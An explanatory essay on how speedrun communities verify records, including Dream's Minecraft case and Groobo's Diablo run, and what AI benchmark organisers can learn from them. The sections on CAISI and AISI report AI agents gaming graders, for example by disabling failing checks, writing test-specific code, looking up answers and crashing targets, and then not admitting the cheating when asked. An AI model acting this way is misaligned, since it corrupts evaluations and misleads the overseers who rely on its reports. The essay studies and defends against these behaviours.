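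When someone changes the game's software, as the Minecraft player Dream did to the odds of getting useful items, the video can be genuine, so moderators need to know how the unmodified game behaves. This knowledge also helps them detect splicing. In Super Mario 64, for example, creatures blink on an exact schedule, so a cut that looks seamless can still disrupt the timing of the blinks.

### From a bare time to a supervised run

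The weakest evidence a player can offer is their word. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* make video optional, although players near the world record should have it and moderators may delete suspicious times. MKLeaderboards' *Rules* for Mario Kart 7 require video for every top-ten record. The video must run from the countdown to the finish, show both of the console's screens, and include authentic game sound.

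Video exposes invented times and clumsy splicing. In 2017 the Spanish-language YouTube channel Badabun posted a Super Mario Bros. run in which the presenter ate pizza while supposedly achieving an exceptional time. Badabun had spliced together clips of other people's runs, and the score and sound didn't match from one clip to the next. Sound is useful evidence because an editor has to hide each cut in the music as well as in the picture. Speed Demos Archive wants an audio track with only the game's sound, so that commentary can't cover a cut.

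Raw footage is the uncut recording from which a player made the published video. Pemonlist's *Rules*, which cover levels in the platform game Geometry Dash, require it for the hardest levels. A full recording is best, but five minutes of play at each checkpoint is enough. Moderators can then see the player's earlier failures, which are tedious to fake. The recording must also include the sound of the player's clicks. If the clicks are faint, a display of the player's inputs can serve as supporting evidence, but it can't replace the sound. Pemonlist also bans software that adds click sounds.

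A hand camera shows whether a person is making the right movements. For levels designed for two players, Pointercrate's *Raw Footage* page, which covers another Geometry Dash ranking, requires a clear, continuous view of the keyboard or other input device to prove that one person did everything. But hand-camera footage doesn't prove that the person played at full speed. Schmooey, a respected Guitar Hero player, sometimes slowed the game down, played it on camera and then sped up the whole video. Other times he filmed himself miming and combined that with fake gameplay. He collected nearly $3,000 in community bounties before jerky body movements and hand positions that didn't fit the notes helped give him away, and he eventually admitted to cheating.

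Files from the game itself can be harder to forge than a video. Doom's demos are the classic example, and *Verification Recordings*, a notice for Minecraft runners, requires logs, world files and evidence of past attempts for any run under 17 minutes. A moderator can play back a replay file's inputs in an unmodified copy of the game, which rules out video editing, but the file doesn't show whether a person or a program entered them. If a tool-assisted run begins from a saved game, TASVideos also requires a second input file that produces that save, as proof of the starting point.

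Supervision by an official in the same room is much stronger evidence than a livestream, provided the official also controls the equipment. Livestream viewers see only what the player sends them. During a Games Done Quick charity marathon, a player called Mekarazium presented a splice of prerecorded attempts as a single live run. At one point the camera showed him scratching his head while his character kept fighting.

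### Refusing a run without calling it fake

No community could demand all this evidence for every entry, and speedrun.com doesn't expect it to. Its *Moderation Rules* call for more scrutiny of higher-ranked runs. Besides watching a first-place run in full, moderators can ask players with highly competitive times to demonstrate their skill by streaming over a period, or to submit a long video with many attempts. One board's rules, quoted in *Proof standards of top runs*, require top runners to be ready to hand over a raw recording of the whole session and the folder containing the game world. Moderators may ask other runners for the same evidence, but rarely will.

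Under the *Moderation Rules*, moderators ask whether the game's community believes a run is legitimate or feels it needs more proof. The rules reject both "innocent until proven guilty" and its opposite, so moderators can refuse a run without proving that anyone cheated. For example, if a newcomer with no other recordings submits a world record without sound, the moderators can leave it off the board and say only that the evidence is insufficient.

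This is unfair to an honest newcomer who set a record, but requiring moderators to prove cheating before refusing a run would be worse, because the safest strategy for a cheater would then be to submit as little evidence as possible. Communities can reduce the unfairness by publishing the requirements beforehand, so that players know, for example, to leave the microphone on.

The same rule would suit AI leaderboards, where organisers may hesitate to accuse a large company of fraud but could mark a score as unverified and explain what was missing. Tying scrutiny to rank would work less well, because a company looking for a cheap model may care a lot about a score in the middle of the table, while few people care whether a speedrun is 122nd or 130th. Organisers should also check the best result in each price range.

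### Signatures and the player's own machine

Moderators have to use a lot of judgment, so a mathematical guarantee is a natural alternative to look for. Tirmazi (2025), in *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play*, describes several failed attempts to find one, using a small platform game written for research.

The attempts relied on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that other people can check. Tirmazi's modified game signs a record of the time, the player's keypress and the state of the game, then stores the signature in a few pixels of each frame. If anyone changes the frame's record, the signature no longer matches it.

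Embedding a signed time in the pixels of each frame works fairly well if the game runs on a trusted server that sends only pictures to the player, because the player then can't alter the software or slow down its clock. The signed times also expose splicing, since they wouldn't be continuous across frames from separate attempts. One practical difficulty is that ordinary video compression would probably scramble these pixels, so the player would have to keep an exact copy of the stream.

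The server still can't identify who or what is pressing the keys. Tirmazi recorded an honest run in which the character walked the wrong way and turned back, then deleted those keypresses from the log. The edited inputs were indistinguishable from those of a second honest run in which the player went the right way the first time. Checking the timing for natural irregularities doesn't solve this, because a program could learn to imitate them from recordings of real players.

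If the game runs on the player's own machine, the signatures stop working too. The game needs the secret key to sign each frame, so the key must be on the machine, where the player can look for it. Even without finding the key, the player could change how high the character jumps and let the game sign the false result. Tirmazi doubts that any meaningful guarantee is possible when the player controls the software, memory, clock and keyboard, but doesn't prove that every scheme must fail.

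A developer that tests a model on its own computers has the same kind of control, so a signed log from the developer shows only that the developer signed it. Often an outside organiser runs the test and sends each question to the developer's servers. The organiser has a reliable record of the answers but can't see what produced them, much as Tirmazi's server received keypresses but couldn't detect whether a person made them. The developer might have generated five answers and returned the best one, or used a different model from the one it sells. The organiser could rule this out only by running the model on machines it controls.

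### What a benchmark can ask for

The gaming evidence has rough equivalents in AI testing.

| Evidence in games | Equivalent for a benchmark | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the run | The model's published answers | How the model arrived at them |
| Raw footage and input display | The full trajectory | Whether the developer edited the record or left out other attempts |
| Replay file | Released code and model | What the developer trained the model on |
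| Supervised run | A re-run by the organiser | What the developer trained the model on |

Published answers let other people repeat the scoring and find mistakes in it, but an answer the model copied looks the same as one it worked out. A trajectory usually shows the difference, and some benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, require one. SWE-bench publishes trajectories for its leaderboard entries. After people discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's version history, outsiders checked these trajectories to see how much the loophole had affected the results.

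Trajectories can also reveal differences in test setup that nobody intended to hide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff learned this only by reading the other testers' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow internet access.

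Released code is the closest thing to a Doom demo, but it is less exact because a model may answer the same question differently on the next try, while a demo plays out identically every time. Code is also of limited use if the developer keeps the model private.

### What CAISI found in its transcripts

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search of the agency's old test transcripts for agents that had passed tasks in unintended ways. They call all such behavior cheating, although much of it fits the narrower term reward hacking. They distinguish solution contamination, where an agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

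CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to review them (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three models each received a transcript, its score, the intended solution and a list of things to look for. They rated their confidence in each suspicion from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

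| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts with a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the target without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

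On Cybench, where the goal is to find a secret piece of text, the search turned up three such passes by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks after reading newer code, and o4-mini passed five without a real fix. In one of those five, o4-mini turned off a failing check in the program. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found the same loopholes on CVE-Bench, which suggests that the tasks were as much at fault as the models.

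These shares are averages over models whose rates differ widely. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes entirely from o4-mini, which showed the behaviour on 1% of the tasks. A one-point change in score can decide which of two models ranks higher, so a rare behaviour can matter if only one of them shows it.

Spot checks would probably have missed the false passes that CAISI found in SWE-bench Verified transcripts. There were seven among 2,490, so someone who read 50 transcripts at random would have had only a 13% chance of seeing at least one. A moderator who spot-checks a speedrun from the middle of the leaderboard takes a similar risk.

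Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, though none guessed correctly. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests, which was useless because the scoring system restores the original tests first. CAISI treats all its counts as minimums, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

Some of this broke no rules, because CAISI had never told the agents that they couldn't look up Cybench walkthroughs. It has since added clearer rules and restricted internet access. When the reviewer models didn't have the intended solutions, they raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles, where the secret text can be hidden in many legitimate ways.

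### Asking the agent

An agent's own account of whether it cheated may not be reliable evidence, though it would be much easier to get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked newer models about their cheating and reported the results in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model tested had tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

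The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence. They often took a forbidden step without discussing it, and sometimes they considered whether it would be cheating and then took it anyway. A moderator wouldn't accept a runner's own account as proof, and benchmark organisers have even less reason to accept an agent's, so they need a record of its actions.

AISI says that, as far as it knows, none of its published results includes an undetected false pass. Its staff read transcripts by hand as well as using an AI monitor. CAISI and AISI have since worked with other testers on a shared method for building such monitors, described in CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. AISI has also helped build Inspect Scout, a free tool for building them.

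### Contests that run the code again

The organizers of a few AI contests repeat the winning run themselves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. The record in May 2026 was 81.2 seconds.

Training results vary slightly from run to run, so a single run that reaches the target loss of 3.28 might be lucky. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. If the true average missed the target, logs this good would turn up less than 1% of the time.

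djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how the 81.2-second record met this standard. Ten runs on the team's own machine had an average loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error of the average is 0.00105/√10, or about 0.00033, which puts the result roughly four standard errors below the target. The team could have saved another second by using the old method and stopping training slightly early, but the loss would have averaged 3.283. Without the proof requirement, that would have been an easy way to take the record.

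The choice of machine affected the time more than the improvement did. The old code took about 81.8 seconds on the official hardware, 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with the same type of processor, and 80.4 seconds on a machine with newer H200 processors. Someone with the newer processors could therefore have appeared to beat the 81.2-second record with the old code unchanged. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, prevents this by having the official runs done on one company's machines.

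Entrants who change only how efficiently the hardware runs, and not the learning method, are exempt from proving their loss, since it shouldn't change. But a record holder's tests later showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, actually averaged a loss of 3.281. Jordan let them stand because the likely cause was a change he had made himself while retiming an earlier record. That was fair to the entrants, but the episode shows that organisers should test the loss even when they don't expect it to change.

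OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, has the same exemption in its *Record submissions* rules. Those rules are otherwise strict. A new record must beat the previous one by a set margin at p < 0.01, and entrants who try many random seeds to find a lucky one risk disqualification. The contest received more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says staff reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard but couldn't inspect every submission by hand, so an AI system flagged submissions for people to review. Participants' coding agents added to the work by copying high-scoring entries that broke the rules.

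### Three repeats and a slow disk

There has been an unusually open argument about how to count re-runs in a smaller contest. In July 2026, vineeth98 launched a speedrun for LoRA, a way of adapting an existing model by training only a small add-on. On the main track, entrants must get a particular model to 57% on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The organiser re-runs every record three times on identical hardware, with new random seeds, and counts the average time. Each version of the code gets only one official check, so entrants can't keep resubmitting the same code until they get a lucky set of runs.

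On a second track, two of the three repeats took about 525 seconds, but a slow disk made the third take 953. The average was 11 minutes 8 seconds. The organiser made a rule to discard and repeat any run that took more than 1.5 times the median. A commenter objected that two slow runs out of three would raise the median enough to avoid being discarded, and that removing only slow runs would make the times look too fast. The organiser agreed and withdrew the rule. Each run now loads its data before the clock starts, and the official time is 8 minutes 45 seconds.

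Repeat runs still differ by 2–5%. If 5% is the standard deviation s of a single run, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of s√(2/3), or about 4%. That is 21 seconds on a 525-second record, and a clear lead would need to be about twice that. The organiser has said that gaps smaller than the normal variation will count as ties.

The LoRA contest publishes every official check, whether it passes or fails. But the organiser admits, in a discussion on Product Hunt's *LoRA Speedrun* page, that nobody can see what people tried on their own machines before submitting.

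### What stronger proof costs

Re-runs are affordable in these contests because the runs are short. One Parameter Golf entry could use eight processors for up to 20 minutes, or about 2.7 processor-hours. But repeating GPT-6 Astra's Standard run on ARC-AGI-3 three times, at $26,098 each, would cost more than $78,000. Leaderboards could reduce that cost by repeating only a random selection of tasks. If a developer reports 80% and a re-run of 200 tasks gives 60%, the gap is far too large to be chance, although a re-run of that size would be too small to settle a dispute over two percentage points.

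Reading transcripts takes staff time. AISI says the extra checking delays its results, and that cheating can sometimes make a test unusable, as it largely did when the independent evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Volunteers running a leaderboard would struggle to read the transcripts for every entry, which is another reason to concentrate on the results people rely on most.

Developers also have secrets to protect. A full transcript can reveal how a model reasons and how the company's harness works, which would help competitors copy them. Even AISI didn't get full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A developer could show its transcripts to the organiser in confidence, as Minecraft runners send extra files to moderators. Other people would then have to trust the organiser, but that is better than trusting the developer.

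Another problem with publishing transcripts is that the next model may train on them, and they contain the test questions and often the answers. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. It also suggests sharing solution files only on request, since they help reviewers catch copied answers but would also give a model the answers to copy.

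Even a complete transcript covers only what happens after the test starts. Suppose one agent fixes a bug in four confident steps because it understands the program, and another takes the same steps because it remembers the published fix from training. Their transcripts could be identical, just as Tirmazi's edited log looked like an honest run. Running the test again wouldn't distinguish them either, because the second agent would remember the fix again.

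The training contests partly avoid this problem because the organiser repeats the training. A NanoGPT entrant can't add the test text to the training data without leaving it in the submitted code. The LoRA contest is less secure, since its entrants start from a finished model and the re-run covers only what they add. No leaderboard could repeat the whole training of a model like GPT-6 Astra, so its organisers would need new questions to find out whether the model had memorised the old ones.

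## How suspicious results are investigated

Moderators sometimes begin to doubt a run long after the player submitted it, when the only evidence left is the video. They can still calculate how unlikely the events in it would be in an unmodified game, or look for events the game could not have produced. Minecraft moderators did the calculation in 2020 for Dream, a popular player. In 2024 a group of programmers and speedrunners looked for impossible events in a Diablo record that had stood for 15 years.

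### 42 pearls in 262 trades

In October 2020 Dream, who then had about 12 million YouTube subscribers, submitted a random-seed Minecraft run of 19 minutes 24 seconds. According to Dot Esports, it ranked fifth.

To reach the dragon at the end of the game, a player needs up to 12 "eyes of ender", each made from an ender pearl and blaze powder. Runners get pearls by giving gold to creatures called piglins, which hand back a random item. They get the powder from rods that creatures called blazes sometimes drop when killed. The game's files set the chance of getting a pearl at 20/423 (about 4.7%) per trade and the chance of getting a rod at one half per kill.

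Viewers counted Dream's pearl trades and blaze rod drops over six consecutive livestreams. He received pearls in 42 of 262 trades, compared with an expected 12.4 or so (262 × 20/423), and rods from 211 of 305 blazes, compared with an expected 152.5 (305 × ½).

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least k successes in n tries is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = k to n and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tries succeed. For example, the chance of at least six heads in ten coin flips is about 38%. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) gives 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods. These are p-values: the chance of a result at least this extreme if nobody had changed the odds.

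Multiplying them gives about 1 in 20 sextillion. The moderators called this estimate naive, because people had picked out Dream's streams for being lucky.

### Correcting for the choice of evidence

Dream had already objected that the sample began where his luck seemed odd, ended when he reached a personal best, and left out five other streams.

The moderators agreed that the sample was biased and tried to correct for it. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 20 heads in a row. The chance that 20 particular flips all land heads is about 1 in a million, but the chance of such a streak anywhere in the 100 flips is about 1 in 26,000. The second figure is the right one if the investigator searched all 100 flips for a streak.

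The moderators first corrected for the choice of when to stop counting. They imagined a malicious investigator, "Shifty Sam", who recalculates the p-value after every trade and stops when it looks worst for Dream. They calculated the chance that Sam would reach a p-value as low as the real one at any point in the first 262 trades. This correction roughly doubled the p-value for pearls and made the one for rods about five times larger.

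A runner also stops trading in each attempt after getting enough pearls. Ending on a lucky trade in this way doesn't inflate the total, because the next attempt continues the count with the same 4.7% chance on each trade. Only the decision to stop playing altogether can bias the total.

The second correction accounted for the choice of streams. Dream had made 11 streams, which contain 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 stretches of one or more consecutive streams. If each stretch has a probability p of looking this lucky, the chance that at least one does is at most 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁶. The true chance is smaller because the stretches overlap.

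The third correction accounted for the choice of runner, because people would have investigated any runner this lucky. It used the same formula, with 1,000 in place of 66. The rods needed neither of these corrections, since people checked them only because of the pearls.

| Corrections so far | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Stopping | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
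| Choice of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | Not needed |
| Choice of runner | 1 in 1.2 million | Not needed |

The moderators then combined the two results using Fisher's method, because multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence. For example, two unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.25. For two independent p-values with product q, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of q(1 − ln q). This is about 0.60 for two values of 0.5, and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Dream's final pearl and rod figures.

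The moderators' last correction was for the choice of statistic. An investigator might have checked many random events, such as flint from gravel, and reported only the two luckiest. The moderators allowed for ten kinds of event, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so they multiplied the probability by 90. The result was 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, or 1 in 7.5 trillion. The 1 in 177 billion that many news reports gave as the moderators' finding is the pearl figure before any correction.

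### Could a bug explain it?

These calculations assume that every trade and every kill is independent, so the moderators read the game's code to check this. The random number generator for trades is set only when a world loads, and other parts of the game draw thousands of numbers from it every twentieth of a second. Each blaze gets a new generator when it dies. A bug would therefore have had to favour Dream in two separate mechanisms over six sessions, without also favouring other leading runners, whose rates were much lower.

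In the announcement *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*, the moderators rejected the run as illegitimate "beyond any reasonable doubt". They chose a higher standard than speedrun.com requires, since the site allows moderators to reject a run without proving cheating.

### The rebuttal and the admission

Dream hired an astrophysicist through the consulting company Photoexcitation to write a response. The astrophysicist put the odds at about 1 in 10 million and argued that they were not extreme enough to rule out an unmodified game. The moderators replied that the response applied its methods incorrectly and that even 1 in 10 million suggested a modified game, according to GINX TV's *Minecraft Speedrunning mods reject Dream’s response* (2020). Smith reports in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team* that on 31 December the moderators said "numerous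 qualified sources" had found considerable flaws in the calculations.

The moderators thought only one criticism was arguable, that they had allowed for just ten kinds of random event. The response had used 37. The moderators disagreed with that number but said it wouldn't change their conclusion, and they were right. Replacing 10 × 9 = 90 with 37 × 36 = 1,332 gives a probability of about 1 in 510 billion. Readers could check this because the moderators had published their data and code along with the result.

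On 30 May 2021 Dream admitted that he had used "a disallowed modification" in about six streams, and wrote that the moderators had been "mostly right", according to Kotaku Australia (2021). He said it was an accident. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* reports his explanation that a developer working on his other videos had put better odds into a modification on his own computer, and that Dream hadn't known it was active.

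He also said that his logs had shown only a standard add-on called Fabric API, which turned out to be inaccurate. If the moderators had relied on his logs, they might have cleared him.

The statistics are very good evidence about the game's odds, but they don't show whether Dream knew about the modification or what he intended. The moderators concluded in their report that somebody had modified the game "in order to manipulate" the two rates, but the counts would be the same if he had forgotten to turn the modification off. His intentions didn't matter for removing the run, though they could matter for a penalty.

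### Why the figure is not the chance of innocence

Tirmazi describes the moderators' result as a proof that the probability that the run was not fraudulent is at most 1.326 × 10⁻¹³. This is a common mistake, because the figure is the chance of such luck in an unmodified game. Working out how likely it is that a game with such luck was unmodified also requires knowing how common modified games are.

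Suppose ten of the 10,000 players on a leaderboard cheat. A statistical test for improbable luck flags all ten, but it also flags one in every 1,000 honest players, or about ten more people. About half of the flagged players are therefore honest, even though each honest player had only a 0.1% chance of being flagged.

The same reasoning applies to Dream with much smaller numbers. The 1 in 7.5 trillion figure already allows for 1,000 runners, so it should be compared with the chance that any of them would get such luck from a modified game. Suppose only one runner in 10,000 has a modified game, and only one modified game in 100 gives luck this extreme. The chance is then about 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. That is about 7.5 billion times the chance of such luck from an unmodified game, so the probability that Dream's game was unmodified is about 1 in 7.5 billion.

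This probability is 1,000 times higher than Tirmazi's wording implies, but it is hardly a defence. Even with the astrophysicist's figure of 1 in 10 million, the same assumptions give a chance of only about 1 in 10,000.

Assumptions about how common cheating is matter much more when the evidence is weaker. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) analyses Hikaru Nakamura's streak of 45 online chess wins, after the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned his results. It puts the chance of such a streak from honest play at 2.86%. Assuming a cheater would be certain to produce the streak, the probability that Nakamura was honest is about 74% if one player in 100 cheats. If one in 10,000 cheats, a rate the paper takes from another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, the probability is about 99.7%.

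That case also shows why investigators have to correct for selection. University of Toronto's *Statistical scientist Jeffrey Rosenthal wades into the chess scandal that’s making headlines* explains that Nakamura's streaks were more likely because he played so many games, often against much weaker players. Twelve coin flips have a 1 in 4,096 chance of all landing heads, but 10,000 flips have about a 70% chance of including twelve heads in a row. During one 116-game streak, Nakamura's rating averaged 3,017 and his opponents' averaged 1,526. By the usual rating formula, a player with that lead in every game would have about a 98% chance of winning all 116.

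### A Diablo game that never existed

In Diablo (1997), the player descends through 16 randomly generated levels and kills the demon at the bottom. In January 2009 Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, submitted a run of 3 minutes 12 seconds to Speed Demos Archive. It was a segmented run, in which the player could save the game, retry each part many times and join the best attempts. The archive published it and Guinness World Records listed it.

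Cecil and Brown explain in *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun* how the run came under suspicion. In January 2024, the Diablo runner Funkmastermp asked Allan Cecil, who leads a community of tool-assisted speedrunners, to help make a tool-assisted run of the game. They took Groobo's route as a starting point and noticed inconsistencies.

Diablo takes its seed from the date and time, to the second, when the player starts a new game. It uses that seed to calculate 16 more, one for each level, and stores them in the save file, so saving and reloading can't change a level's layout. Only about 2.2 billion starting times are valid, so modern computers can generate every possible game.

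In the video, the stairs down are very close to the entrance on each of the first nine levels. They are seven tiles away on levels 1 to 4, five on levels 5 to 8, and three on level 9. Over several weeks, the team searched every possible seed, including those with dates the game doesn't accept. None produced that sequence of levels.

The team then looked for each level separately. It found exact matches for 13 of the 16 and a partial match for level 9. The matching games all started between 22 and 24 December 2008. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game, so the run combined at least 13 playthroughs.

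Every game has one of these seeds, so if no seed produces the levels in the video, no single playthrough could have contained them. Investigators don't need to estimate luck or correct for someone choosing a lucky run, because no number of honest attempts could produce the run in the video.

Other details were inconsistent too:

- The title screen comes from version 1.09 of the game, but the main menu a few seconds later is from version 1.00. Groobo also uses a glitch that makes the player invulnerable, which the developers had removed by version 1.07.
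- A ring that he picks up on level 4 is missing from his inventory 22 seconds later, and then it comes back.
- A monster on level 9 drops a staff called Naj's Puzzler, although no seed that produces this level also produces the staff there. The only two seeds that put the monsters where the video shows them correspond to dates in 2056 and 2074, which the game can't use.

The final fight was also suspicious. The team estimated that Groobo's character was at level 12, based on the magic power displayed. A fireball at that level does at most 45.5 points of damage to Diablo, who has 833 hit points, so killing him takes at least 19 fireballs. Groobo used exactly 19, which would require nearly maximum damage every time.

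The team rebuilt the fight from the same seed. For the first 1.5 seconds, the monsters behaved as they did in the video, but then they acted differently. The reconstruction matched the video only when the team raised the fireball's damage to that of a level 26 character. Reaching that level would have required killing most of the monsters in the game first.

### Groobo's defence

The team's first attempts to contact Groobo failed, but he replied in August 2024 after a WIRED journalist reached him. "My run is a segmented/spliced run," he wrote, adding that he had never passed it off as anything else. He confirmed using a separate save file for each segment.

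The run was in a segmented category and viewers knew that it contained cuts, which partly answers the accusation of splicing. But the archive's rules at the time described segments as a way to save a game and continue it later, which implies one continuing game. Under those rules, segmentation also wasn't meant to make a run easier or quicker to produce. Choosing every level from a different game does make it easier, since the player never has to find a single game with good levels throughout.

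The defence doesn't explain the staff or the fireballs. In his 2009 notes, Groobo wrote that he had "manipulated" the staff to drop early, but in notes for an earlier run he had written that players can't manipulate drops. He told Cecil that he had used a character editor, but only for research and not in any recorded segment. Cecil and Brown accept that he may not have meant to deceive anyone.

On 10 September 2024, Speed Demos Archive removed all of Groobo's Diablo runs and said it could reverse the decision if he provided "something concrete". The discussion of penalties and corrections covers what Guinness did and what should happen after such a finding.

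### Why it stood for 15 years

The archive's reviewers in 2009 mostly discussed video quality. They expected cuts in a segmented run, so a cut wasn't suspicious in itself. They also had no practical way to check whether two levels could belong to the same game. The 2024 team used a reconstruction of Diablo's source code by other enthusiasts and enough computing power to search billions of games.

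The record also discouraged the people most likely to expose it. Diablo speedrunning declined because nobody could get close to Groobo's time, so fewer people knew how lucky a normal game could be. Funkmastermp began to doubt the run only after years without seeing similar luck.

Groobo's time of 3:12 was possible. In 2024 the team submitted a tool-assisted speedrun of a single Diablo game that took 1:46 under the archive's timing. Investigators who checked only whether a player could finish the game in 3:12 would have cleared him.

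An AI benchmark score that nobody can reproduce may lead other researchers to think they are doing something wrong, as Groobo's record did with other players. If a later model reaches the same score legitimately, that doesn't make the earlier result genuine.

### Nobody knows an AI model's honest odds

The Dream calculation worked because Minecraft's files contain the exact odds of getting a pearl. Benchmarks have no equivalent. To calculate a p-value for a model that answers 450 of 500 questions correctly, investigators would need to know how many it would have answered correctly without any exploit, which is what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

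Shuffling avoids this problem by creating a comparison with known odds. Researchers have used the idea on language models since 2023. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and usually gives a higher probability to text it has memorised. Suppose a benchmark is a file of 1,000 questions in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file has no basis for giving that order a higher probability than any other. A model that was trained on it may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

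To run the test, a researcher measures the probability that the model assigns to the file in its published order and then to m shuffled copies. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled copies at least as probable as the original) / (1 + m).

If the model assigns the original a higher probability than all 999 copies, the p-value is 1/1,000. This holds however good the model is, because its ability affects the original and the copies alike.

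A very small p-value would need a huge number of shuffled copies, but the researcher can get one with less computation by dividing the file into blocks. Suppose there are 50 blocks, and for each one the researcher subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original. If the differences average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√50, or about 0.28. The average is then 2.8 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is about 0.003.

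### What the shuffling test misses

The shuffling test detects only leaks in which the model has learned the questions in their published order. Many models learn test material in other ways. For example, a model can memorise a SWE-bench Verified repair from the software project's own pages without seeing the benchmark file, so it never learns the order of the tasks. The test could easily have missed the memorised repairs that OpenAI found by questioning models. It would also miss leaks from a developer that trained on paraphrases or shuffled the questions before training.

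The test can also raise false alarms. If the questions go from easy to hard, or if one refers to the one before, the published order is more natural, and a model that was never trained on the questions may still assign that order a higher probability. To reduce this risk, researchers can shuffle questions only within groups of similar ones, but they have to decide what counts as similar.

The test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text. Outsiders can compute these for a model they have downloaded, but most leading developers don't reveal them for text someone else supplies. The models whose scores attract the most attention are therefore often the hardest to test.

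A researcher who runs many tests also needs the moderators' corrections. Checking 40 models against 25 benchmarks takes 1,000 tests. If no model is contaminated and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.001 or less is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Publishing that one result without mentioning the other 999 would make the evidence of contamination look much stronger than it is.

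Finally, a small p-value doesn't mean the leak had a large effect on the score. With enough questions, the test could detect that a model saw the file once in training, even if this never helped it answer anything. Minecraft moderators can reject a run once they know the game was modified, but readers of a benchmark also want to know what the score would have been without the leak. For that they need new questions, like the ones Scale AI wrote to compare with GSM8K.

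### Looking for impossible answers

Benchmark investigators can come closer to the Diablo method by looking for answers that a model couldn't reasonably have reached by solving the task. OpenAI did this when it noticed GPT-5.2 passing tasks that required details missing from their descriptions.

Mistakes in an answer key are useful for the same reason. Suppose a benchmark has 20 four-option questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that knows the subject should usually choose the true answer and be marked wrong. Even a model that always avoided the true answer and guessed among the other three would match the key only about seven times. The chance of matching it 15 or more times by such guessing is about 1 in 6,000, so memorising the key is a better explanation for a score that high.

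When a model gives the same wrong answers as a benchmark's answer key, it may have seen the key in training, or the model and the people who wrote the key may have independently made the same easy mistakes. An investigator could check whether other models choose the same wrong answers, including some that finished training before the benchmark existed. If the older models choose them just as often, the model probably made the mistakes on its own.

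This is much weaker evidence than in the Diablo case, because nobody can search every way a model might have reached an answer. It is stronger when the match is long and arbitrary. A model choosing among four options could easily match by coincidence, but it is very unlikely to coincidentally produce an unusual function name that appears nowhere in the task.

### Can an improvement be too large?

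A leaderboard could also look for records that improve too much. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied how records usually improve, using 1,731 world records from 25 speedrun categories. The improvements followed a power law, so each new record tended to gain less than the one before. The typical size of the t-th improvement, as a fraction of the current time, is roughly

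e^α · t^β,

where α and β vary by category and average about −2.48 and −0.93. The first improvement is typically about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the fortieth about 0.27%.

Individual records vary widely around this trend, and about 95% of improvements fall within a factor of 7.4 of the prediction. For a ten-minute run, a typical fortieth improvement is 1.6 seconds, but anything from 0.2 to 12 seconds would be normal.

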